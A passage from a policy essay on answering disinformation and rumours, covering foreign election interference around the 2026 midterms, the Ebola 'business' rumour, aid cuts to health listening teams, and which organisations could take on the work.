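A second obstacle was distrust among the people who were supposed to receive the warnings. The FBI sent state officials a routine email offering help with the midterms. Lyngaas and Perez report that some federal officials feared suspicion of such messages would hinder cooperation and give foreign adversaries an opening. Rehiring the staff would not remove that suspicion.

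Outsiders did some of the work, exposing the false video about James Talarico within about a day. But they had a public video to examine, and they lack some of the government's powers. In 2024 the Justice Department seized internet domains that Russian trolls were using, and Cyber Command attacked the computer servers of at least two Russian companies. One person briefed on that operation told CNN it slowed the trolls, although they kept producing content until Election Day. Nobody can say whether fewer such operations in 2026 changed any votes.

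### Complaints that only conduct can answer

Even a more open or better-staffed listening team would not know what to say if the complaint it heard was true. An article reproduced in HIFA's *How to Treat the Disinformation ‘Virus’ Undermining Health and Democracy* (2026) attributes the burning of Ebola tents at Mongbwalu in May 2026 to misinformation and mistrust. In the same article, WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, stresses the need to "listen, connect, and communicate". Doing so is useful, but it would not resolve a true complaint, such as one about unpaid nurses.

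The "Ebola business" rumour combines claims that need different answers:

- Somebody invented the disease. A laboratory can show that this is false.
- Officials are stealing the money. Only an audit that outsiders can read would settle this.
- Health workers are going unpaid. Late pay was still a problem in November, and only the wages themselves would answer this.

A ministry that replies only to the first claim may seem to be avoiding the other two. If it calls the whole rumour misinformation, people who know an unpaid nurse will have reason to doubt the ministry's laboratory results too.

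An organiser could exploit this by having AI retell the true story of the unpaid nurses in a thousand voices. A platform might remove the accounts as fake, but the nurses would still be unpaid, and the removals might look like a cover-up. Paying the wages would work better than issuing a correction, because the nurses could then tell their neighbours they had been paid.

The same applies to politics. Accounts linked to China blamed data centres for higher electricity bills in 2026, and many Americans who had never seen those accounts may have been worried about their own bills. Officials who dismissed the complaint as Chinese propaganda would insult these people, but answering it would mean taking a side on energy policy, which opponents are entitled to contest. In a health emergency, almost everyone wants nurses to be paid and infections to fall, so officials who change what they do are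 less likely to look as if they are campaigning.

### What aid cuts put at risk

Health listening teams depend on money from the same governments whose programmes people complain about. The United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and left WHO, where it had been the largest donor, in January 2026. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. These cuts affected all kinds of health work, so they don't show how many listening staff lost their jobs. AIRA was still publishing its bulletins in May 2026, so some of the network survived.

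Listening is easy to cut because its benefits are hard to prove. Donors can see the empty shelves when vaccine deliveries stop, but they wouldn't notice if a team stopped logging rumours. A team that restarts in an emergency lacks earlier records, so it can't tell whether a complaint is new or has circulated for years. Volunteers who haven't visited for a year may have to introduce themselves again.

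Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates HIFA, a global network for access to reliable health information, wrote in May 2026 that both HIFA and the Global Coalition for Evidence, which WHO launched in 2024, had "near-zero capacity". He blamed fragmentation as well as a lack of money, and argued that even ten more initiatives would not solve the problem. He was asking for funds for his own organisation, but his point about fragmentation also applies to listening teams, which often collect similar comments for different donors.

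### Who could do the work

No organisation has the data, the powers and the public's trust that the whole task requires.

| Possible responder | What it can see | What it can change | Why people may doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Hotline calls, clinic records, intelligence | Services, wages, laws | It has political interests and can punish critics |
| Independent institute | Public posts, surveys, any data that platforms share | Public knowledge of a campaign | Its donors may have interests |
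| Social media platform | Accounts, logins, private reports from users | Which accounts and posts stay up | It earns money from attention and may keep its findings secret |
| AI company | Use of its own models | Who may use those models | It chooses what to disclose and may favour its own product |
| Local organisation | What people say in homes and meetings | How an answer reaches a community | It may take sides in local disputes |

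Governments have to take part, because only they and their donors can pay nurses or change burial rules. But governments are also the least suitable judges of political speech. A government can lower the risk of judging it badly by answering only claims that others can check, and by leaving decisions about online accounts to people who don't work for it.

Independent institutes are best suited to publish findings about a campaign, provided they also publish their methods and mistakes. Because they cannot punish anyone, people may find it less threatening when they monitor public talk. Their independence depends on money, though. State and local election officials shared their own information centre for years, but the federal government paid for it and ended that support with one budget decision. Having several funders from different countries or parties would make such an institute harder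 to close and harder to accuse of bias.

Platforms and AI companies can see coordination that others can only suspect. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) urges them to step up detection and publish regular reports on foreign campaigns, but acknowledges that they can choose not to. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers were pressing the companies for stronger safeguards two weeks before the midterms. In the Philippines, Facebook took its findings to the same government that was running the fake accounts, which shows the weakness of relying on companies. If they had been required to inform an independent institute in the country under attack, Filipinos would have had a better chance of finding out.

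Local organisations are often the best placed to listen and reply, since they hear what people don't post and can return with an answer. Some evidence suggests that accountable neighbours persuade better than strangers, but it is not conclusive. These organisations would lose their advantage if people began to see them as informants. A Red Cross volunteer can promise a family that notes of their conversation will contain no names and will go only to health workers, but the promise offers little protection unless the ministry that reads the notes has agreed not to pass them to the police.
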